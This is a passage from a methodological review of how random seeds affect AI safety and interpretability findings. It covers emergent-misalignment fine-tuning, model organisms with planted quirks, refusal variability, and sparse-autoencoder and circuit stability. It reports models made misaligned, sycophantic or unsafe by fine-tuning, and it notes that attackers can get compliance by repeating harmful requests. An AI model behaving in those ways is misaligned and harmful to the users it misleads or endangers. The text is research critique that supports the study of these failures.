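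Whether a result passes the "significant on both seeds" test for replication depends heavily on how noisy each measurement is. On seed 100, a gap of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B was significant, but a larger gap of 1.34 in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was not. The DeepSeek measurement was much noisier, probably because the paper excludes code completions, and a base model fine-tuned on code may produce a lot of them. Llama-3.1-70B missed the consistent group because its p-value on one seed was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold.

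The true gap can be the same on two seeds even if only one gives a significant result. Suppose the gap is the same on every seed and each run has a 50% chance of detecting it. Half of all two-seed experiments would then produce one significant and one non-significant result, making the model look inconsistent. Only a quarter would find a significant gap on both seeds.

Testing the difference between the two gaps is a better way to see whether the seed mattered. The paper doesn't report this test, but we can calculate a standard error from each gap and its p-value. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the standard errors are about 1.06 and 0.89, so the difference of 0.95 between the seeds has a standard error of 1.38 and a p-value of about 0.49. For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, the p-values are about 0.14 and 0.07, assuming the second gap was as noisy as the first. None of the three "inconsistent"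 models gave significantly different results on the two seeds.

The clearest difference is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper puts in the unaffected group. It went from +0.33 to −0.37 (p ≈ 0.005). On seed 200, the copy trained on secure code was significantly worse than the copy trained on insecure code. With 11 models tested, at least one would show a p-value this small by chance about 5% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

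All these tests, including the paper's own, use individual completions as the sample, which is pseudoreplication. A second seed only partly protects against false alarms. The earlier comparison of two identical procedures had a false-positive rate of 63%. About half of those false positives would point towards misalignment, so two seeds would both falsely show misalignment about 10% of the time.

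Treating each gap as a single data point avoids this problem. The differences between paired seeds imply a standard deviation of about 0.53 points for one gap, including response noise. Pooling that estimate over the 11 models with two results gives a 95% interval of about ±0.8 for a model's average. On that basis, Llama-3.1-70B (+1.5), DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base are all clearly above zero. The pooled interval is too narrow for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base because its measurements were noisier than most. Even so, the headline figure of two misaligned models in 12 is probably too low.

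The paper doesn't discuss it, but the table also shows a larger gap with seed 200 than with seed 100 in all five models that were misaligned on at least one seed. Across the 11 models, the gap was 0.47 points larger on average with seed 200, with a p-value of about 0.03. Perhaps the seed sets the order of the training examples, so every model saw the same order under seed 200, and that order happened to produce more misalignment. If so, the models don't provide independent evidence about the effect of seeds, and it would have been better to give each model its own pair of seeds.

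### When misalignment appears during training

The paper's main practical advice is to stop training early, because models usually learn to write insecure code before they become misaligned. The researchers looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure copy wasn't significantly worse than the secure one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40 on both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 on the first seed and step 12 on the second. A developer who chose a stopping point from the first seed would have trained the second model for too long.

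Seeds made an even bigger difference on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* describes two patterns. Some models become untruthful while still learning the coding task, so stopping early doesn't help. Others learn the task first and become untruthful later. The paper gives two examples of the first pattern, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on seed 200 and Llama-3.1-70B on seed 100, but each model followed the second pattern on its other seed. At its last safe checkpoint, Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of the task on seed 100 and 93% of it on seed 200. Noise in the significance tests may explain some of this, but a pattern that reverses from one run to the next is unlikely to be a fixed property of the model.

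Seeds matter less when the effect is large. The same researchers fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly misaligned. That advice is much closer to test questions about harm than insecure code is, so most of these results were probably far past the significance threshold.

### Three seeds and a large contrast

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a contrast much larger than the effect of the seed. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code and on eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. They made three datasets for each kind of advice, with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, and two for code, one secure and one insecure. They fine-tuned with three seeds per dataset, which produced 78 models, and asked each model 44 questions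 that might bring out malicious or unethical answers.

In all nine subjects, misalignment appeared after training on bad advice or insecure code but not after training on the good versions. The researchers plot each seed separately, not just the average, so readers can compare the gap between conditions with the variation among runs.

Three runs per condition would be weak evidence if the experiment covered only one subject. Even if the training data made no difference, the three models trained on wrong answers would all score higher than the three trained on correct ones in one experiment out of 20. But the chance of this happening in all nine subjects is negligible. The same contrast appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. The result is strong evidence about GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence about other models, because all the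 models tested come from closely related versions of GPT-4o.

The paper also reports that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice. This comparison has 24 models on each side, so the grading is a bigger concern than an unlucky seed. The researchers counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, so this rule may have lowered their misalignment scores. More seeds would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

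Not all of the paper's results use three seeds. Its comparison between absurd answers and one of the model's internal features uses one model per dataset.

### Five fine-tunings on harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tests this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two popular sets of ordinary questions and answers, that leave out safety-related questions. The researchers trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

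Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations, so the rise doesn't depend on the choice of seed. Its size is less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The range of five normally distributed values averages 2.33 standard deviations, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. With 440 requests, response noise has a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, and subtracting its variance leaves a τ of at least 3.3 points.

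That figure comes from the combination with the widest spread, out of 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and sampling temperature, so τ is probably lower in most of the others. When the researchers tested a single fine-tuned model five times, its scores also varied enough to affect how someone might interpret the result. Testing at temperature 0 removes most of this response noise, but the scores of the five fine-tuned models still differed.

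The paper warns that a researcher with only one model could reach the wrong conclusion about temperature. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped. This concern may be overstated, because a researcher can test the same model at both temperatures, and most of the effect of its particular training run will cancel out. It is more relevant whether each of the five models became more harmful at the higher temperature, and the overlap doesn't show that.

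In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with Llama's own answers and again trained five models per dataset. These models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. This suggests that most of the damage came from the content or style of the original answers rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, and the repeated runs help support that causal claim.

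The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini five times on Alpaca through OpenAI's paid service. These models varied a lot but were safer on average than the original, perhaps because OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning. Each run cost $17.42, about $87 in total. A run on Dolly cost $37.95, and the researchers did not repeat it.

### Separating the training method from the seed

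Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with seven methods to test whether the training method affects how easily the tools find the quirk. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers concluded that the method has a large effect.

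To support this conclusion, they needed to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the seed, which they did for one of their six combinations of quirk and base model, the cake quirk in the small model OLMo2-1B. They trained this model three times with each method, changing the order of the training data. In the other five combinations, they trained only one model for each version of the training, so the differences between methods also include differences between runs.

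In the repeated combination, the tools' scores varied much less between data orders than between methods. This is good evidence that method matters for the cake quirk, but weaker evidence that it matters for the other two quirks. The researchers acknowledge that their tools generally detected the cake quirk poorly, which leaves less room for scores to vary. They lacked the resources to repeat the training for every quirk.

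The same 21 models show how much the quirk itself varied. The original OLMo model gave answers with the false cake facts 3.2% of the time. After training, the rates were:

| Training method | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, built into the original training | 30.6% | 33.6% | 30.1% |
| Preference training afterwards, with unrelated data | 29.7% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
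| Preference training afterwards, without unrelated data | 28.5% | 30.8% | 29.2% |
| Example conversations, with unrelated data | 29.0% | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Example conversations, without unrelated data | 30.6% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| Synthetic documents, with unrelated data | 24.4% | 25.5% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic documents, without unrelated data | 23.4% | 28.5% | 24.8% |

The standard deviation between runs, pooled over the seven methods, is about 2.1 points. The standard error of each rate is also about 2 points, so response noise could explain all of the variation. τ might still be a point or two, because those standard errors include differences between prompts, and every run used the same prompts. Either way, the effect of data order is small compared with the rise from 3% to over 20%.

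Even this much variation can disturb a matched experiment. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data so that the methods would produce similar quirk rates, because a tool might find a quirk more easily in a model that shows it more often. In the first run, the quirk rate from preference training with unrelated data was only 0.9 points below the rate from the built-in method. With the same settings, the gap was 9.5 points in the second run and 7.1 in the third.

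If researchers tune one procedure to closely match another on a single run, the match will probably be worse with a new seed, because part of it was luck. If the two procedures must match on average, researchers have to check the match over several runs.

### Variation from sampling alone

Many safety studies that vary the "random seed" never retrain a model. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four existing chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label varied across the 20 answers for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

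Some of that variation comes from changing the temperature. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests received different labels across the five seeds. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did, partly because of small numerical differences on GPUs and partly because of the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. Results also differed between judges. For the same Llama 3.1 answers, 20 per request, one judge gave mixed labels to 32% of requests and another to 27%.

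Borderline requests caused much of the disagreement. For nearly 90% of requests for copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same label. Answers varied less than that for all 15 requests about self-harm. Models may refuse more consistently when their safety training gives them a clearer rule.

These figures aren't directly comparable to the spreads between training runs, which look smaller. A single differing label is enough to put a request among the 18% to 28%, even if the model's overall refusal rate barely changes. For Llama 3.1 at temperature 1.0, about 207 of the 876 requests changed label. Even if the model had a 50% chance of refusing each of those 207 and always gave the same verdict on the others, its overall refusal rate would vary between sampling seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel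 out. A run effect doesn't cancel in this way, because it is the shift that remains after averaging over a model's responses.

Sampling variation matters more to someone who cares about individual requests. For Llama 3.1 at temperature 1.0, one answer matched the majority label of all five answers 90% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. An attacker can also repeat a request. Larsen estimated that this would take a median of two attempts for the 454 combinations of request and model in which at least one of the 20 answers complied fully.

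Low sampling variation doesn't guarantee that retraining will give the same result. In Lanyon and colleagues' study of machine unlearning, the methods that looked perfectly stable on one trained classifier gave the most varied results when the classifier was retrained.

### How large is the spread?

The table below collects the repeated-training results and the three language-model runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest run, so it tends to grow with the number of runs, averaging 1.1 standard deviations for two runs, 1.7 for three and 2.3 for five. All the standard deviations include response noise, so τ is probably somewhat smaller.

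These figures suggest that a τ of 5 points is towards the upper end for rates of harmful or unusual behaviour, but they come mostly from small models and a handful of runs. A smaller τ can still produce misleading results. If τ is 2 points, the average rate is 20% and each of two models gives 1,000 responses, the usual test would show a significant difference about 29% of the time even though both models were trained with the same procedure.

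| Study | Runs per condition | What the researchers measured | Range between runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | 2 | Gap in alignment score between secure and insecure copies, on a 10-point scale | 0.04 to 1.36, depending on the model | 0.53, pooled over 11 models |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | Misaligned answers | Separate points on a chart | Separate points on a chart |
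| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | 5 | Unsafe requests fulfilled | 9 percentage points in the most extreme case | About 3.9 percentage points, estimated from the range |
| Szablewski and colleagues | 3 | Answers with false cake facts | 1.4 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the method | 2.1 percentage points, pooled over seven methods |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | Accuracy | 7.7 percentage points | 4.4 percentage points |

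## Do interpretability findings survive a change of seed?

An interpretability finding may fail to recur because a retrained tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, breaks down the same model differently, or because a retrained model works differently internally. Retraining the tool takes fairly little compute but tests only the first possibility. Testing the second requires retraining the model, ideally from scratch.

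### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

An autoencoder's features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one autoencoder may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. To compare two autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with exactly one in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They run the algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared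 only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less).

Paulo and Belrose changed only the instrument seed, which set the autoencoder's starting weights. They kept the language model, the training text and its order the same. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42%.

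Some features recur in almost every run and others in almost none. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight.

Some unmatched features are still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which texts activate it. Features that recurred more often scored better on average, but many unmatched features also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted correctly 86.5% of the time, yet its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10.

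Seed dependence is a particular problem for negative findings. If training an autoencoder with a new seed finds thousands of interpretable features that the last one missed, the absence of a feature from one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model lacks it. This matters for researchers who hope to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous.

Reusing a seed can also create false agreement. Another team reported that features matched well between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the autoencoders sharing a seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had told them that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same one.

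### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, agree that autoencoders depend on the seed but argue that the features lost between runs are mostly unimportant. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a feature with a similar decoder vector, using the same cutoff of 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in 5% or fewer.

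There is no single figure for how stable sparse autoencoders are. The 75% average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%, but the studies used different language models and looked at different parts of them. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. They found less overlap between larger autoencoders, which may explain much of the low figure for Llama.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by switching features off. Because unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, the researchers switched off four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. This still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than switching off stable features. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to mention capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring"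 appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable features.

These results are reassuring about ordinary text but less so about safety, because a feature that is crucial only in rare situations would have little effect on the average prediction.

The paper also gives a geometric argument. Suppose a model stores several related concepts as directions within a plane. An autoencoder can describe any point in that plane using many different sets of axes, and its starting weights may determine which set it learns. Two autoencoders could then cover the same plane without sharing any axis.

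Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that this can happen. They created 100 known features, 80 pointing in unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a plane. The autoencoders found the 80 unrestricted features almost every time, but the features they learned for the other 20 had about a 25% chance of recurring.

In the real autoencoders, the region spanned by one seed's unstable features approximated the region from another seed well. However, these regions are much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. Two regions of that size would overlap a lot by chance. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't show that every unstable feature arises this way. If the argument is broadly right, though, a claim about a group of related features is more likely to survive a new seed than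 a claim about one of them.

The type of autoencoder also matters. This table shows their results for types with similar numbers of active features per token. Explained variance measures how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations.

| Type of autoencoder | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
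| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, reconstructs the activations best but produces the largest number of unstable features. JumpReLU produces about a third as many and reconstructs the activations almost as well. Longer training reduces the share of unstable features only up to a point. For TopK, that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

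Retraining an autoencoder with a new seed can also expose findings that don't come from the model's training. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Descriptions of the features could still get high scores, but few of the features recurred with a new seed. A researcher who checked only the descriptions could have mistaken the features for something the model had learned.

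### Retraining the model

Each of these comparisons kept the language model fixed. Van der Wal and colleagues varied the model itself by repeating the pretraining. Their PolyPythias are 45 extra runs of Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the training sequences.

Broad measures rose along similar paths across seeds. These included accuracy and the performance of probes for linguistic information such as parts of speech and names.

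Individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa between seeds was about 0.5, which means two models choose the same option about 62% of the time on a test with four options and evenly spread answers. Small models guess a lot, so larger ones might agree more.

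Two of the ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model were outliers, with unusual accuracy and sudden spikes in training loss. A researcher who picked one run at random would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier.

The probe results show that the models contain similar linguistic information, but not that they store it in the same way. Each model had its own probes, so the scores could be equally good even if the models stored the information in unrelated directions.

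### Attention heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared individual attention heads across seeds in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. An attention head controls how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. They pretrained 26 designs of small language model, using 50 seeds for most designs and five for the largest, which have the architecture of GPT-2 small.

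They recorded each head's attention pattern on 100 prompts and compared it with the patterns of all heads in the same layer of another run. They kept the similarity score for the closest match, then averaged these scores over all other runs. An average of 1 means every other run has a head with the same pattern.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models, and longer prompts also lowered the scores. The high scores in early layers are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because heads in early and late layers were also similar to the other heads in their own model, which made it easier to find a close match in another run. The middle layers had the most distinctive heads, which are presumably the ones researchers most want to explain.

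Training deeper models with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, made their heads more stable than training with the older Adam method. The two methods produced models that performed almost equally well. If this holds for larger models, τ for an interpretability finding may depend on training choices that have little effect on behaviour.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. They used a different similarity measure for it, one that ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But the result fits with PolyPythias, where the models' broad content was similar even though their individual answers differed.

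### Circuits

Researchers who study circuits often use the indirect-object task. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which attention heads carry the answer. They ran a model on two prompts with different repeated names and copied the outputs of chosen heads from the first run into the second. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads for which the success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

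They tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture. The five share a training recipe and differ only in their seed. With a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the five needed two. GPT-2 small had a different training recipe, so its extra head isn't evidence of a seed effect. Comparing the five isolates the effect of seed, and at this threshold their circuits were all the same size.

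At a 95% threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three. Task accuracy did not reveal this difference, since all six models scored between 98.9% and 99.8%. But a difference in circuit size can exaggerate the difference between models. If the best pair of heads works 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, the reported circuit sizes are two and three, even though the pairs work almost equally well. In one model, the size went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Reporting the success rate of the best pair would avoid this problem.

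Response noise makes the threshold harder to use. He and colleagues examined claims about circuit size that were false because the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold. Researchers who estimated success rates from 100 prompts would have accepted such a claim 38% of the time, and still 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts.

Circuits of the same size can also be in different places. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) pretrained a 51-million-parameter model six times, with different training seeds, on simple stories mixed with a memory task that requires recalling a secret code given earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but Xu's method for finding the important heads picked a different set in each.

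The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a circuit that appears in head 3 with one seed and head 10 with another may be the same. But Xu found that the layers differed too. With one seed, the method picked four heads in the first of eight layers, and removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%. With another seed, it picked four heads in the last two layers, and removing them reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%.

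In the second model, removing the four first-layer heads with the same numbers as those in the first model's circuit reduced accuracy to 25%. Xu concludes that both models use these heads. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the reported control removed only heads from the last two layers. Removing four other first-layer heads might have done as much damage. The two models' circuits do differ, but it isn't clear by how much.

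### Persona features after repeated fine-tuning

Persona researchers usually start from an existing model and repeat only the fine-tuning. The limited evidence suggests that internal changes are more consistent in this case. In one informal check, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on bad medical advice, with three seeds each. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how much they had changed and kept the top 200 from each run. The three lists had 145 features in common for Llama and 158 for Qwen. Three random lists of 200 would share fewer than one feature on average, even if the autoencoder had only 10,000 features.

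The researchers had highlighted ten features in each model as relevant to misalignment, based on a single fine-tuning run. For Llama, all ten appeared on all three lists. For Qwen, nine appeared on at least two lists, but only five appeared on all three. The overlap between whole lists is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular feature will recur, which matters because researchers usually write about particular features.

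The cutoff at 200 makes the features look less consistent across runs than they are, because a feature that slips from 190th to 210th drops off the list. The researchers also found that 93% to 100% of the top 100 features from one run appeared in the top 200 of the others. So the same features tend to change most, but their exact ranking varies.

This check varied only the fine-tuning seed. All three runs started from the same pretrained model, and feature numbers can be matched across runs only if the features come from the same autoencoder. Given Paulo and Belrose's results, a new autoencoder might not contain some of the ten highlighted features.

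### Random controls need several seeds too

A seed can also affect a result when no model is trained. To test whether a group of attention heads matters, researchers often remove it and measure the damage, then do the same with a random group of the same size from the same layers. If the random group does much less damage when removed, the chosen heads probably have a special role.

Xu used this control to study induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting B after "A B ... A". A seed determined which random heads to remove, and Xu used seed 123 throughout the main experiments.

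Pythia 1B predicted the right token in 4.05% of 2,000 test sequences before any heads were removed. In one version of the control, removing 11 random heads chosen with seed 123 raised this to 36.05%. Xu then tried eight more seeds, which averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, seed 123 gave 0.90% and the eight other seeds averaged 1.12%. Seed 123 was therefore extreme in Pythia but typical in OLMo, as you would expect when it picks different heads in each model.

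Xu recommends at least five seeds if the effect of the random control is "large or counter-intuitive", and considers one seed adequate if the effect is small and in one direction. Under this rule, researchers would have run more seeds after seeing the 36% result, since removing random heads shouldn't make a model nine times as accurate. But they can apply the rule only after they have seen a result, so they can't use it to decide beforehand whether one seed will be enough. If the first seed had left accuracy near 4%, the control would have looked fine and the rule wouldn't have required more seeds, even though results from other seeds ranged from under 1% to 36%. The rule also leads researchers to recheck surprising results but not convenient ones.

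Some of Xu's other results don't seem to meet the condition for using one seed. The paper describes the effects of its random controls as small and one-sided. But in OLMoE, a third model, removing random heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, more than half the drop caused by removing the induction heads. In OLMo 1B, the equivalent control raised accuracy from 1.00% to 2.20%.

The finding that induction heads matter in Pythia 1B is probably still correct. Removing the 11 heads that Xu's method picked reduced accuracy to 0%, lower than in any of the nine random controls. On its own, this comparison is fairly weak. If the 11 heads were no different from random ones, they would have a one-in-ten chance of giving the lowest of the ten results. With 19 random controls, that chance would fall to one in 20. Each control requires only another round of testing, so there is little reason to use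 just one.

### When the method matters more than the seed

Two researchers can reach different conclusions about the same trained model because they analyse it differently. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using thousands of combinations of published settings, including different ways to remove components, measure the effect and limit the circuit's size. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works, including whether early, middle or late layers contribute most.

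Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

Using the same evaluation metric throughout would reduce the disagreement to 59%, while using the same seed would reduce it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Mahale therefore says that random seeds aren't the problem. That is reasonable for this experiment, but the seeds only selected the prompts. The experiment used one trained model, so it can't show whether retraining would change the circuit.

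Even for prompts, the tiny reduction is easy to misread. Two analyses with the same seed often disagree anyway, because they usually differ in several other settings. The figure doesn't measure how often the statement would change if a researcher drew new prompts and kept every other setting the same.

Research on sparse autoencoders has a similar problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues studied the scores that language models give to descriptions of features. Together, choices about how to score the descriptions caused more variation than the autoencoder's architecture did. The ranking of individual features could also change with the texts and examples used, even when average scores stayed steady. If two papers score their features differently, their results may not be comparable even if both used many seeds.

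Researchers can do something about the dependence on examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a circuit search on many random subsets of the examples and count how often it selects each component. They make a decision about a component only if the searches agree strongly enough to include it or leave it out. They prove that, with high confidence, these decisions would stay the same if somebody added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples, where

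*r* = log(1.5 − *t*) / log(*d*), rounded down.

Here *d* is the probability of dropping each example from a subset, and *t* is the share of searches that must agree. If *d* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.95, the guarantee covers any five changes. In tests on language models, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

The guarantee protects against an unlucky choice of examples. It applies to one trained model at a time, so it doesn't cover what would happen to the circuit if the developers retrained the model with a new seed.

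## What have persona transfer experiments found, and how many runs stand behind them?

Researchers have found persona transfer between topics, personas and models. Some of these findings come from more than a thousand training runs, and others from a single fine-tuned checkpoint. Even a very large experiment may include no repeat runs with new seeds, because researchers often use their compute to test new settings or models instead.

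### From one topic to another

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They taught the unsafe persona using bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested the models on five other topics. They taught sycophancy using legal or medical advice, then tested on four other topics.

They also varied the training settings, especially the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². A model barely changes at the lowest rates. The most strongly affected models gave unsafe answers to up to 98% of questions on the training topic.

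The researchers then compared each model's persona rate on the training topic with its rate on a test topic, after applying the probit transform to both. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a rate can't fall or rise much further. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite, so the researchers replaced *k* persona responses out of *n* with (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1).

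On this scale, the results fall close to a straight line:

probit(rate on test topic) = α + β × probit(rate on training topic)

The slope β measures how much the persona strengthens on the test topic as it strengthens on the training topic. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, models with rates of 10%, 50% and 90% on the training topic would have rates of about 10%, 31% and 61% on the test topic.

For each pair of topics, the five models fall roughly on the same line. Changing the learning rate or the LoRA settings mostly moves a model along that line, so a developer who uses these settings to reduce transfer will also weaken what the model learns. Models trained to be sycophantic on one topic are about equally sycophantic on the test topic, which was not part of the training.

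When all five models are pooled, R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis. A harder test fits the line to four models and uses it to predict the fifth model's rates. The median R² was then 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning the line predicted worse than the fifth model's own average would have.

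The median prediction error was nearly the same for both personas, at 10.1 percentage points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy. R² compares the error with how much the rates vary, so sycophancy may look more predictable by that measure partly because its rates varied more. An error of 10 points is well above the between-run standard deviations of 2 to 4 points found in other studies, so differences between the models probably cause most of the error.

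OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception. Its slope from extreme sports to medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. Each slope comes from several runs with different settings, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain the difference. But the runs may not be independent. The paper mentions only one seed, 0, for full-parameter fine-tuning, and reports no repeats with other seeds. If the seed sets the order of the examples, as it usually does, OLMo saw them in the same order at every learning rate, and an unusual order could have affected the whole slope.

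Even without repeated runs, the experiment gives good evidence that the two rates fall along a line, but weaker evidence that any one model departs from it. Differences between runs that raise both rates together move a model along the line and don't weaken the fit. A difference that changes only one rate moves the model off the line, but the pooled R² above 0.9 suggests that such shifts are small compared with the wide range of rates.

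Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope for unsafe advice by training only three consecutive layers at a time. Training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics. To check this without fitted lines, they matched runs whose rates on the training topic were within 2 points of each other, which gave 302 pairs of runs and 1,450 comparisons on test topics.

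Across all the comparisons, training the last layers reduced unsafe advice by a median of only 2 points. But many of these models had hardly learned the persona, so they had little to transfer. In the 376 comparisons where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time on the training topic, the median reduction was 28 points, far more than a τ of 5 could plausibly produce. The direction was the same in 94% of these comparisons. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences and warns that comparisons from the same pair of runs aren't independent replicates. About three quarters of the pairs also used the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, so the overall figures are weaker evidence about the other four models.

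The choice of judge affected the rates more than any seed effect reported so far. A judge using the researchers' own instructions classified 25.4% of 547,156 answers to medical and do-it-yourself questions as unsafe. A different judge model, using an older set of instructions, classified only 4.3% of the same answers as misaligned. The relationship between medical and do-it-yourself advice was close to a straight line under both, with similar slopes. The linear relationship therefore depends much less on the choice of judge than the measured rate of unsafe advice does.

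### From one persona to another

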